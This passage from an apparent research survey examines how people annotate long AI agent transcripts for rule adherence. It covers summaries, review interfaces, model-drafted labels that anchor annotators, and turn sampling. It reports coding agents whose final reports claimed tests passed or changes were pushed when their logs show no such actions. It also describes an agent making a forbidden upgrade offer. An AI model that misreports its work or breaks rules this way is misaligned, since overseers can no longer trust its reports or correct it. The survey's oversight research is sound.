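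The overlap protects only against losing context just before a boundary. In the travel-planning run with the misread apartment price, the mistake is at step 74 and the final itinerary is at step 220. They are 146 steps apart, so no segment of 80 steps plus an overlap of five can contain both. An adherence project that gave different segments to different people could miss a mistake like this one, even if everyone had the relevant clause to refer to.

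Zhang and colleagues measured how often the summaries pointed to the decisive error in a sample of 200 runs. The initial list of candidate steps contained it in 51% of runs, compared with 19.5% for a list of the same size taken at regular intervals. Adding the handoff instructions raised the figure from 51% to 63%. Some of the misses may come from the human labels, since annotators often disagreed about which step was decisive. Picking out suspicious steps is also harder than describing what happened.

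DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview wrote simpler summaries for the human annotators. These contained no verdicts and were separate from the label fields, and annotators had to support each label with the original records. These precautions are sensible, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare annotators with and without summaries, so the benchmark can't show whether the summaries improved the labels or only saved time.

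### A redesigned display that raised confidence

The most informative user studies are in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lists its steps with summaries and screenshots.

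In the first study, participants used the ordinary display while the agent worked on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

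Participants found the step list long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" display gave a written justification with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked the ones the agent had met, and then listed the agent's assumptions.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The specification also took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Each display had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did badly. Dividing a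 transcript into phases could mislead annotators in the same way, because a run can look sensible in outline and still break a rule in one step.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full step list, so clicking a requirement opened the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The next table shows the numbers of correct judgments, calculated from the published percentages and average ratings.

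| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

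Participants caught as many wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the original display. With the new display, participants worked somewhat faster when they caught an error, which is a benefit if it holds up in a larger study.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the redesign. An annotation project that rechecks only low-confidence labels would therefore lose its way of spotting these errors. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because each average for wrongly accepted answers comes from only 11 judgments.

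The ticks may have contributed, because the researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's account and gave a requirement a green tick if the agent had claimed to meet it, even when it hadn't. An adherence checklist built this way would have the same flaw. It would show a tick beside "obtained the customer's consent" if the agent wrote that it had, whether or not that was true.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to which display to choose. In the second study, participants liked the full original display least but, on average, ranked it best for checking an answer. *Atlas* (2026) includes a survey that asks users to compare two interfaces on, for example, understanding the agent's decisions and staying oriented in a run. Such a survey can show which interface people find easier, but researchers need runs with known errors to test which one helps people catch them.

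### Looking up facts and finding violations

Other studies have found clearer benefits. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested AgentGUI, an interface that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and shows a timeline and previews of the files the agent produced. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run using AgentGUI and a similar number about another run using an existing dashboard, and half used AgentGUI first. The research tasks in these runs were training an image classifier and improving a prompt for medical questions.

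With AgentGUI, participants took an average of 90 seconds per question, compared with 145 with the dashboard, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. They also reported less mental effort and frustration. One participant scored 50% with the dashboard, while the other seven averaged about 84%, so the typical gain in accuracy was probably smaller than 13 points. Participants were faster on all five types of question, most clearly on those about how long things took and which files the agent produced.

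Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, had similar results with VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a flow diagram. Each subtask has its own card, failed actions are red, and clicking an action opens the original record. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real runs, five with VibeTrace and five with the plain text of a terminal. With VibeTrace they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the text.

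Some of these questions required participants to locate an error or explain its cause, which is closer to annotation than reporting how long a step took. Still, there are several reasons to doubt that the gains would carry over to finding violations.

The participants knew what they were looking for. If the question is which file an agent produced, the answer is somewhere in the run and a reader can stop after finding it, whereas an annotator checking for compliance has to keep reading. Zhao and colleagues also told people where in each interface to find the relevant information, which was a fair way to compare the interfaces but removed much of the search. Yan and colleagues used only excerpts, so participants didn't have to find the relevant part of a long run.

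These displays can also make errors easier to see than violations. In the airline run, VibeTrace's red markings would presumably draw attention to the failed payments. The forbidden offer at step 25 was an ordinary message that caused no software error, so it would look like any other successful step. An annotator who inspected only the red steps could explain the failed payments but miss the violation that led to them.

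An interface can narrow this gap by telling annotators what to look for. *Just Do It!?* (2025) studies agents that press on with a task when they shouldn't. Its annotators saw the task, an explanation with cues about the behaviour to look for, and the complete run with screenshots, all on one screen. Researchers can provide such cues when they have designed the task to provoke a known fault. For ordinary transcripts, a project could turn each clause of the specification into concrete questions, such as "Did the agent offer a different cabin on one flight in the reservation?" This makes breaches of specific rules easier to find, but it won't help with a rule about caring for the user, or with a violation that nobody thought to ask about.

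### Tools built for annotating runs

Ordinary annotation software treats a document as plain text and does not represent one agent delegating work to another. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that converts six log formats into a nested list of steps, with the steps of a delegated task placed beneath the step that delegated it. If a step contains smaller steps, the tool leaves the larger one unselected so that nobody labels the same material twice.

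The nesting helps in one of their examples, where a coordinating agent passes parts of a trivia question to two workers. The final answer is correct, so a label on the whole run would be "success". But the workers wasted eight rounds of searching, and one of them confirmed that a man was an actor although it described him in its own reasoning as a software engineer. An annotator who opens that worker's steps can see the contradiction and mark where it occurs.

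Users write their own questions and labels, and can restrict a question to certain kinds of step. To annotate adherence, they could show the question about cabins only on the agent's messages and booking commands, and ask about severity only after a "yes". This works better for rules that a single step can break than for omissions.

A model can also suggest the questions from a sample of ten runs and propose answers, which Annotrace stores separately from the human ones. This separation makes it possible to study whether people should see proposed answers before making their own judgment.

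Huang and colleagues haven't shown that Annotrace improves human labels. Their kappa of 0.82 measures agreement between two models on 22 answers from six runs. A more useful result is that the tool divided 40 runs into the same 235 units that an earlier team had made by hand. A standard way of dividing runs would make agreement figures from different projects easier to compare.

*From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes Automated Information Triage, a method for selecting what a reviewer should see. It is for evaluations whose transcripts are too large for experts to review consistently. Experts first decide what the evaluation should establish, what counts as success, which milestones matter and how reviewers should judge them. Software then scans the transcript and the files the agent produced, and an LLM judge adds its own analysis.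 The reviewer receives a narrative of the run and a list of key decision points, with links to the source material.

Starting with the experts seems right, because someone has to decide what is relevant before a scanner can pick out relevant passages. For adherence, this would mean first choosing the clauses and working out what a breach of each would look like in a log. But listing key decision points already involves judging that the rest of the transcript matters less. The keynote treats three questions as open: where assisting a reviewer becomes judging automatically, whether the signals are valid, and whether the method transfers to other tasks.

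### What a summary can leave out

The main objection to summaries is that they can omit the detail that breaks the rule. An accurate summary of the middle of the airline run might read, "The customer asks about business class, and the agent offers an upgrade within the budget." The upgrade violates the cabin clause because it covers only one of the two flights, but a summariser that isn't checking for that clause could easily leave this out. The summary also makes the step look safe, because the customer wanted to stay within the budget.

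Omissions in summaries are a particular problem for adherence annotation because many violations are small compared with the task. A summary of a three-hour coding session should mention that the agent repaired a database, but it may well leave out that the agent also made one unauthorised change to a configuration file. Giving the summariser the relevant clause of the specification would help, but choosing what to include would then come close to judging whether the clause was broken.

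Summaries are riskier still when the agent under review wrote them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 sessions with real developers. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. Most of the omissions reflect the reports' brevity, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Each claim counted towards at most one action, so such a report could cover no more than 7%.

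The unsupported claims are more troubling than the omissions. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed that it had only run text searches through the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository, but had only checked their status. A person examined 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle and found no supporting action for 63 of them. Because the sample was limited to such claims, this isn't the error rate for reports in general. A language model checking the same 99 claims accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported ones, so a second model may not be a dependable check on a summary.

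Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that reports resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. If so, reports would be least reliable about departures from the plan, which annotators may particularly want to know about, but part of this pattern comes from how the resemblance was measured. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The score can favour the plan only when the agent departs from it. The examples of untested code are therefore better evidence than this trend against relying on agents' reports.

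Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. Participants questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred displays based on observable actions. A separate model's summary of the action log should be safer to rely on than the agent's own report, as long as it doesn't just repeat the agent's commentary, but it can still omit important details.

### Requiring quotations from the original

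The usual defence of summaries is that they only tell annotators where to look, and that every label must cite the original text. LongRCA Bench used this rule, which protects well against false statements in a summary. For example, if a summary says that all tests passed when none were run, an annotator will discover the error when looking for the test run to cite.

Requiring citations makes reported violations more trustworthy, but it does much less to catch violations that annotators miss. If the summary of the airline run leads an annotator to skip step 25, they will mark the clause as "complies" and there will be no quotation to check.

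A genuine quotation can also mislead. An annotator might quote an agent's email to a caterer as a violation of the user's ban on unapproved emails, without having seen the later message in which the user relaxed the ban. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' automatic method checks that a cited handoff instruction appears in the log, but not that the instruction contains the error attributed to it.

Shared summaries can make labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 100 violations, and the summaries omit all evidence of 30 of them. Two annotators read the same summaries, and each independently finds 90% of the other 70. They find 63 each, with about 57 in common. Estimating the total from this overlap gives 63 × 63 / 57, or about 70, so the estimate misses all 30 omitted violations even though the annotators agree well.

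One remedy is to have the second annotator work without a summary, at least on a random sample of transcripts. If the second annotator keeps finding violations in parts the first one skipped, the summaries are obscuring violations. It also helps to record which steps each annotator opened, although an annotator may open a step without reading it. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed important information.

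A filter is safer than a summary for checking specific clauses. For the cabin rule, software could extract every message to the customer and every booking command verbatim, and leave out the rest. The annotator would still need the surrounding context for doubtful cases, but would know exactly what the filter had removed.

A project can also test its summaries before anyone relies on them, using violations that people found by reading whole transcripts. Other readers see only the clause and the summaries, mixed with summaries of compliant transcripts, and choose which stretches to open. If they fail to open the right stretch for 10 of 50 known violations, readers who rely on the summaries would miss about 20% of similar violations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. The true figure could be higher, because the original readers may also have missed some violations.

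## Machine-proposed labels and the risk of anchoring

A navigation summary only describes a transcript, whereas a pre-annotation proposes a label for a human to accept, correct or reject. For the airline run, a summary might be "The agent offers a business-class upgrade on the outbound flight," while a pre-annotation might be "Step 25 violates the cabin clause."

Pre-annotations can lead an annotator to accept a wrong proposal or to overlook a mistake the model didn't propose. For example, a model might blame the airline run's failure on step 33, where the agent suggests a split payment that the software doesn't support. The suggestion is a real mistake, so an annotator could easily agree that it caused the failure and stop looking. At step 15, the agent wrongly says that travel insurance waives change fees. If the model doesn't list that step, nothing prompts the annotator to check it.

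Missed violations are probably the bigger danger for adherence labels, because a transcript in which the labeling model missed every violation looks the same as a compliant one.

Both mistakes can come from anchoring, the tendency for people's judgments to move towards an answer they have already seen.

### Three ways to use a model's draft

Liang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to narrow the search for the decisive error in failed web-search runs. The model received the question, the agent's wrong answer, the correct answer and the complete run, and proposed a few regions where the error might be, each with a short reason and a suggested cause. One annotator then checked every region against the run. Annotators could change a region's boundaries, choose an earlier step, replace the suggested cause or discard the proposal. They wrote the final annotation themselves, including instructions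 for repairing the run.

In *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted every label for each coding run and cited evidence for it. Two people then separately reviewed the full run, checked the evidence and decided on every label. The kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 that Zhao and colleagues report therefore measure agreement between people who had seen the same draft.

For TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to name the critical error step in each failed run. The models received the correct task specification and details of the failure, such as the failing tests. The three annotators then received the same information and all three proposals, and the annotators' majority choice became the label. When the proposals conflict, annotators can at least see that the answer is open to doubt, which they could not see from a single draft.

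### What TrajErrBench's match rates can show

Qi and colleagues measured how often each model's proposal exactly matched the final human label, and later tested the same models on the same runs without the failure details. The next table gives both match rates.

| Model | Service runs, as proposals | Service runs, as tested | Coding runs, as proposals | Coding runs, as tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
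| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 52.5% | 31.4% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 45.3% | 48.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 41.5% | 55.8% | 10.5% |

Qi and colleagues point out that the rates vary widely and that no single model consistently determined the labels. Annotators therefore did not simply copy one model throughout, but they could still have chosen among the three proposals without looking much further. The rates are compatible with every final label matching at least one proposal, and also with 23% of the labels on service runs and 44% on coding runs matching none.

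Gemini's proposals may have matched 76.8% of the service labels because Gemini was usually right and the annotators would have chosen the same steps anyway, or because seeing the proposals changed what they chose. Even an exact count couldn't distinguish between these explanations. That would require having some annotators label the same runs without seeing any proposals.

The drop between the two columns for each kind of run is equally ambiguous. GPT-5.4 matched 55.8% of the coding labels when proposing them but only 10.5% when tested. The failing tests may have helped it find the error as a proposer, or annotators may have followed its proposals.

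The test scores are somewhat reassuring, because the models that helped make the labels had little visible advantage. The three models that proposed labels averaged 46.4% on the service runs and 15.1% on the coding runs, while the four other models given the same prompt averaged 45.1% and 13.1%. But the labels could still favour language models in general over people, and a comparison among models can't show whether they do.

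### What a draft saves and what it distorts

The main argument for machine-proposed labels is that they save time and money. Liang and colleagues' 1,243 failed runs would take about 4,200 hours to read at ordinary speed, or roughly six months of full-time work for each of their four annotators. A model in Annotrace, Huang and colleagues' annotation tool, proposes answers for a run in three to five seconds, at a fraction of a cent per call.

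Draft labels may also point to suspicious steps that a skimming annotator would have missed. If the draft cites step numbers and quotations, the annotator can check a specific claim instead of starting with an empty form. This is especially useful when the evidence is 150 steps from the violation.

The first objection is that a shared draft can raise agreement without raising accuracy. Suppose two people working without a draft would choose the same step in 40% of runs, as annotators did on LongRCA Bench, and a model's choice would match each person's in 40% of runs too. If each person adopts the model's step in 80% of runs and makes their own choice in the rest, they agree in about 78% of runs. Their accuracy stays the same if the model is right as often as they are. The draft may have raised the kappas in *Failure as a Process* by much less than this, but readers can't tell by how much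 from the kappas themselves.

The second objection is circularity. Researchers often use human labels to test language models, and a model that helped write those labels may score well because its suggestions influenced the annotators.

### Comparisons with unassisted annotators

Nobody seems to have compared assisted and unassisted annotators on long agent transcripts. The closest thing is the audit of *ATBench*, whose reviewers seem to have accepted many proposed labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The controlled experiments use much shorter material.

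Studies don't consistently show that machine-proposed labels save annotators time. In a small test of a tool for labelling opinions in text, *AnnoABSA* (2026) found that suggestions cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. But Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found no saving when 410 people assigned themes to quotations from community conversations, with or without suggestions from a language model. In the main comparison, people took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time.

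The suggestions strongly affected the labels. The overlap between GPT-4's labels and those chosen by at least three of five annotators was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% when annotators saw them. The overlap with labels that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Annotators passed the comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the shift.

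As a result, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted majority and 0.79 against the assisted one, even though its labels were the same in both comparisons. The prevalence of some themes also changed. Unassisted annotators found four quotations in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while annotators with text suggestions found 19. A similar shift in adherence labels would make violations of a clause look almost five times as common.

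These themes were open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show which labels were more accurate. Experts annotating grammar have firmer rules to follow, but they still anchor. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, gave 360 sentences to five students with months of annotation experience. For each sentence, one student annotated the grammar from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two more students corrected the output of automatic parsers, one working from Turbo's output and the other from RBG's. The next table shows how each parser scored against the three sets of labels. The score is the share of words for which the parser gave the same grammatical link as the labels and the same name for that link.

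| Labels used as the standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels written from scratch, but each clearly outscored the other against labels corrected from its own output. Each also scored two to three points higher against labels corrected from the other parser's output than against labels written from scratch. The parsers shared some tendencies, and people who corrected either parser's output adopted them.

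The corrected labels were also somewhat worse. When they differed from the unassisted ones, a fifth student who didn't know their origin preferred the unassisted label in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. This rose to 74% to 85% when a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave. When both parsers had given the approved answer, the unassisted label had little or no advantage.

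Other experiments are more favourable to machine-proposed labels. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found that drafts from a highly accurate parser made grammar annotation faster and more consistent without lowering its quality. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that experts' labels moved towards the model's suggestions. But experts who saw suggestions agreed with those who didn't as well as experts without suggestions agreed with each other, so the shift seems small compared with the experts' ordinary disagreements.

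Drafts can even help people notice errors the model missed. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan had professional translators mark errors in short passages, some starting with errors marked by a GPT-4 system and others starting with none. The researchers also planted nonsense phrases that the system left unmarked. Assisted translators marked 71% of these, compared with 56% for unassisted translators. However, when scoring whole translations, assisted translators rated the version with a planted phrase below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unassisted translators.

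The planted phrases were conspicuous, and the passages averaged only 18 words. One sentence about postponing a meeting ended in "squirrels are never". A plausible false claim at step 140 of a coding run would be much harder to notice. Zouhar and colleagues also found that translators rarely added errors to passages where the system had marked none, and took this as confirmation that the system missed little. Translators who had stopped looking would also add few errors, so the planted errors are better evidence.

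Assistance in this experiment also saved less time than the drop in time per marked error suggests. That measure fell from 71 to 31 seconds, mainly because the assisted translations contained more than three times as many marks. The time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds.

The effort needed to reject a proposal also affects how many errors annotators catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check suggested carbon emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right figure after flagging a wrong one. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't measure how checking them compares with working without them.

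Its lesson about effort probably applies strongly to long transcripts. An annotator can accept a proposed step with a click but may have to search another 155 steps to replace it. For adherence labels, the risk of anchoring probably also depends on the clause. An annotator can prove a proposal wrong under a rule about cabin classes, but could find almost any reasonable proposal acceptable under a clause about care for the user.

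### Designs that limit anchoring

The most direct safeguard against anchoring is to have annotators record their own label before they see the machine's draft. They can then revise their label, and the project keeps both versions. Researchers calculate agreement from the first labels and can use the revised ones as the final answer. The draft can still reveal violations the annotator missed, but most of the time savings are lost because the annotator has already searched the transcript.

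A cheaper option is a blind control group, in which other annotators label a random sample of transcripts without seeing the model's drafts. If final labels matched the model's proposals 75% of the time with drafts and 55% without, about 90 transcripts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 35 minutes per transcript and $25 an hour, labeling the 90 blind transcripts once would cost about $1,300. The blind labels could also help correct a model's scores statistically.

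Liang and colleagues also checked another part of their project, an automatic grader of proposed repairs. An annotator judged 872 requirements without seeing the grader's verdicts and agreed with 91.6% of the verdicts (a kappa of 0.71). The annotator rejected 4% of the grader's passes but accepted 27% of its failures, so the grader was too strict. An annotator who could see the verdicts might have agreed with many of the failures that this one overturned.

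A project with several drafting models could also withhold one proposal at random from each annotator. If final labels match more often with the proposals annotators saw than with the withheld ones, the proposals influenced the annotators. This check takes almost no extra work, but like a control group, it measures only influence, which may improve the labels if the proposals are good.

A project can test whether the model's proposals mislead annotators by planting wrong ones. In the airline run, it could move the proposal from step 25 to step 33 to see whether annotators accept it, or delete the proposal to see whether they find the violation themselves. Both tests require transcripts for which the project already has reliable labels, and the project must exclude the altered proposals from its results. The tests may also make annotators a little more suspicious of later proposals, which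 most projects would probably welcome. Zouhar and colleagues found that translators accepted 84% of the system's marks in the document before a planted error and 73% in the document after it.

Requiring people to approve each proposal explicitly is weaker protection. Berzak and colleagues tried to prevent passive acceptance by adding a marker to every word that reviewers had to remove to approve the parser's answer, but anchoring still occurred. Asking annotators for evidence when they accept a proposal, as well as when they reject it, might work better because the two choices would take more similar effort.

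Researchers can also draft labels with a model they don't evaluate. Liang and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6, although one of the three models they tested was its successor, Claude Opus 4.8. With a single direct prompt, Opus 4.8 identified the exact critical step in 32.1% of runs, compared with 38.3% for GPT-5.5 and 28.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it had no obvious advantage. Still, the parser experiment suggests that excluding the drafter isn't enough, because each parser also benefited from the other parser's drafts. Comparing models with people would require labels written without any model's help.

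As a compromise, Berzak and colleagues propose that people review a draft only where several systems agree and annotate everything else from scratch. This suits grammar annotation, where every word needs a label. When labeling adherence, though, several models may agree that a transcript is compliant because they all missed the same violation, so a project would still need people to check some of those transcripts without seeing the models' labels.

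### When a model writes every label

Some researchers have a model do all the annotation. *LocalLSTC* used GPT-5.6-sol to label failures by computer-operating agents. Two researchers also labelled a sample of the runs, without seeing the model's answers or knowing which method had produced each run. Kappa between the two researchers ranged from 0.47 to 0.79 across the labels, which gives a fair standard for judging the model. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) made a much smaller check, comparing GPT-OSS-120B with one person on 56 steps from eight runs. Kappa was 0.43 for whether a step involved retrieving information, but only 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.11 for grounding. Because only one person labelled the steps, the check can't show whether the model was poor or the categories were unclear.

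In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced where errors entered 95 failed runs and what happened to those errors afterwards. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and completed a form with 38 fields. The researchers do not report agreement between human annotators, and they call a human check of a subset the obvious next step.

The labels have three kinds of support instead. Claude had to tie every location to a specific step or line, so readers can check it. Software confirmed that every form used the permitted values, which shows that the forms were complete but not that they were right. The researchers also compared Claude's answers with existing human labels for 88 runs from Who&When. The step Claude identified as the origin of the error matched the human-labelled decisive step in 45% of these runs and was within one step of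 it in 59%.

Claude was looking for the earliest point at which things went wrong, which can come before the decisive step, so perfect agreement wasn't the goal. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11, and the researchers examined those 11 by hand. Agreement within one step was 66% on the shorter runs (median nine steps) and 45% on the longer ones (median 33). Two steps chosen at random would be that close about 31% of the time in a nine-step run and 9% of the time in a 33-step run, so the real decline is smaller than it looks.

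The comparison with the Who&When labels supports only the locations. The study's most striking result is that 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared, and that agents acted on it in only seven runs. Those labels don't cover this, so the result rests on Claude's reading alone. To check it, two people could label 30 of the runs blind. At the 27 minutes per run that Who&When's annotators needed, this would take about 27 hours of work in total, and probably more because there are 38 fields to fill in.

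## Labelling a sample of turns or reading the whole episode

Annotation also costs less if people label only some of the turns in each transcript. Whether that is enough depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose a model violates a clause in 100 turns across 100 conversations of 200 turns each, or 0.5% of all turns. If it does so once per conversation, every conversation contains a violation, but if it does so 20 times in each of five conversations, only 5% of conversations do.

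A random sample of turns from all the conversations estimates the 0.5% directly, but it gives the same answer in both cases. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know how often a model lectures its users, but a bank that wants to know how many customers had money moved without their permission needs the share of episodes that contain a violation.

### The chance of catching a violation

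Suppose an annotator labels 20 randomly chosen turns of a 200-turn conversation. If the conversation contains one violation, the sample includes it 10% of the time. If it contains five, the chance that the sample misses them all is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) = 0.587

where each fraction is the chance that one more violation also falls outside the sample. The annotator therefore sees at least one of the five about 41% of the time. To raise that to 95%, they would have to label 90 turns, and to have a 95% chance of seeing a single violation they would have to label 190.

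Labelling a sample of turns therefore underestimates the share of conversations that contain a violation, by an amount that depends on how many violations each conversation contains. If annotators find a violation in 4.1% of conversations, 41% of conversations could contain one violation each, or 10% could contain five each. Counting second violations in the sample could help distinguish these cases, because about a fifth of the conversations with a detected violation would show another if each contained five, and none would if each contained one. But in 500 conversations, that is a difference of only about four conversations.

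Sampling turns is still an efficient way to find examples of violations. Suppose that 25 of 500 conversations contain violations and that annotators have time to label 10,000 turns, either every turn in 50 conversations or 20 turns in each of the 500. If each of the 25 contains a single violation, annotators should expect to find two or three of them either way. If each contains five, they should still expect to find only two or three of the 25 conversations by reading 50 in full, but about ten by sampling. They can then read those ten in full.

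### Turns from the same transcript

A model that misreads a rule tends to keep misreading it, as the agent in the airline run did with the single-flight upgrade. *SAGE* (2025), which tests agents against simulated customers, used an LLM judge to score every agent reply in 150 conversations, and many of the low-scoring turns repeated the same error. Twenty labels from one transcript therefore carry less information than twenty from different transcripts.

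Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of turns labelled per transcript and r is the correlation between turns from the same transcript. r is 0 if those turns are no more alike than turns from different transcripts, and 1 if they always share a label. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would give the same precision. The next table does this for r = 0.2.

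| Turns per transcript | Transcripts | Labels | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 208 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 40.8 | 245 |

If 5% of turns are violations, 1,000 independent labels would give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but labelling 20 turns from each of 50 transcripts would give about 3 points. Labelling every turn in those 50 transcripts takes ten times the work and barely reduces the margin, because the estimate still comes from only 50 transcripts.

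The 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have published r for adherence labels. The value of r surely differs between clauses. A model that adds unwanted headings probably adds them throughout a conversation, which makes r high. For a clause that a model breaks at most once per conversation, r is close to zero. A pilot of a few dozen transcripts would give a rough estimate of r.

### Half the labels for a long summary

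The best-known test of partial labelling is *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), for which freelancers checked 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, most of them a little over 200 words long. Three people judged whether each unit of a summary, roughly a clause, was faithful to the source, and the summary's score was the share of units judged faithful. The researchers then drew random subsets of the labels to see how well each subset reproduced the full scores.

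With half the labels, Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was between 0.78 and 0.89, so roughly nine in ten pairs of summaries came out in the same order. The spread between annotators' scores grew by 30% to 40%. On the biomedical summaries, when 30% or less of the units were labelled, annotators' scores varied more than the ratings of people who gave the whole summary one rating. But 30% of a 200-word summary is only a handful of clauses, so this doesn't rule out sampling 20 turns from 200.

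The result is less encouraging for adherence than it looks. The subsets came from annotators who had labelled every unit, so the test measures the error from having fewer labels, but not whether someone who reads only half the text judges that half as well as someone who reads all of it. The summaries also contained many errors, and Krishna and colleagues warn that partial annotation may miss problems when errors are few, as violations usually are.

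Labelling fewer units also did not save much reading. Most of the five annotators the researchers questioned said they had to read the entire source, typically 3,000 to 5,000 words, before they could judge any part of a summary. In a separate test with planted errors, annotators took a median of 41 seconds per label overall, but 116 seconds per label for the first five units of a summary. Starting a new document therefore added about six minutes.

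This matters for the choice between many transcripts and many turns. One turn from each of 1,000 transcripts looks best in the table above, but the annotator would have to get into 1,000 transcripts. If that takes c minutes per transcript, and each label then takes t minutes, the most precise use of a fixed budget is to label

m = √[(c / t) × (1 − r) / r]

turns in each. With ten minutes to get into a transcript, half a minute per label and r = 0.2, m is about nine. Twenty turns from each of 50 transcripts would take 1,000 minutes. In the same time, annotators could label nine turns from each of 69 transcripts, which is worth 239 independent labels instead of 208. The gain is small enough that a project needn't calculate m exactly.

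Highlighting the relevant passages of the source cut the time for the first five units from 116 to 85 seconds but didn't make annotators faster overall. Annotators who move between transcripts label only a few units in each, so a navigation summary may save them more time than it saves someone reading a whole episode.

Krishna and colleagues also found that giving each annotator a different random subset produced more accurate scores than giving everyone the same one. A project that does this still needs two people to label some of the same turns in order to measure agreement.

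### Four ways to choose the turns

Annotators always need the clause and the standing instructions, meaning the system prompt and any user instructions still in force. What else they need depends on how the project chooses its turns.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Other earlier text to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random turns | Simple estimate of the share of turns in violation | Each turn needs its own context | Anything the clause depends on, such as earlier tool outputs |
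| Contiguous windows | Turns provide context for one another | Neighbouring turns tend to be alike | The few turns before the window and a summary of the rest |
| Stratified by position | Shows whether the model gets worse | Late turns have a long history | As for random turns, with most for the late ones |
| Weighted towards flagged turns | More violations per label | Estimates need reweighting | As for random turns, with the flag hidden |

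Contiguous windows are the quickest to read but make the clustering problem worse. Suppose a 200-turn conversation is cut into ten blocks of 20 turns and the annotator reads one block at random. If five violations all fall in one block, the annotator has a 10% chance of seeing any of them, compared with 41% if the 20 turns are picked individually at random. Fixed blocks do give every turn the same chance of being read. A 20-turn window that starts at a random point underrepresents turns near the ends of the conversation, since only one of the 181 possible windows includes turn 1, while 20 include turn 100.

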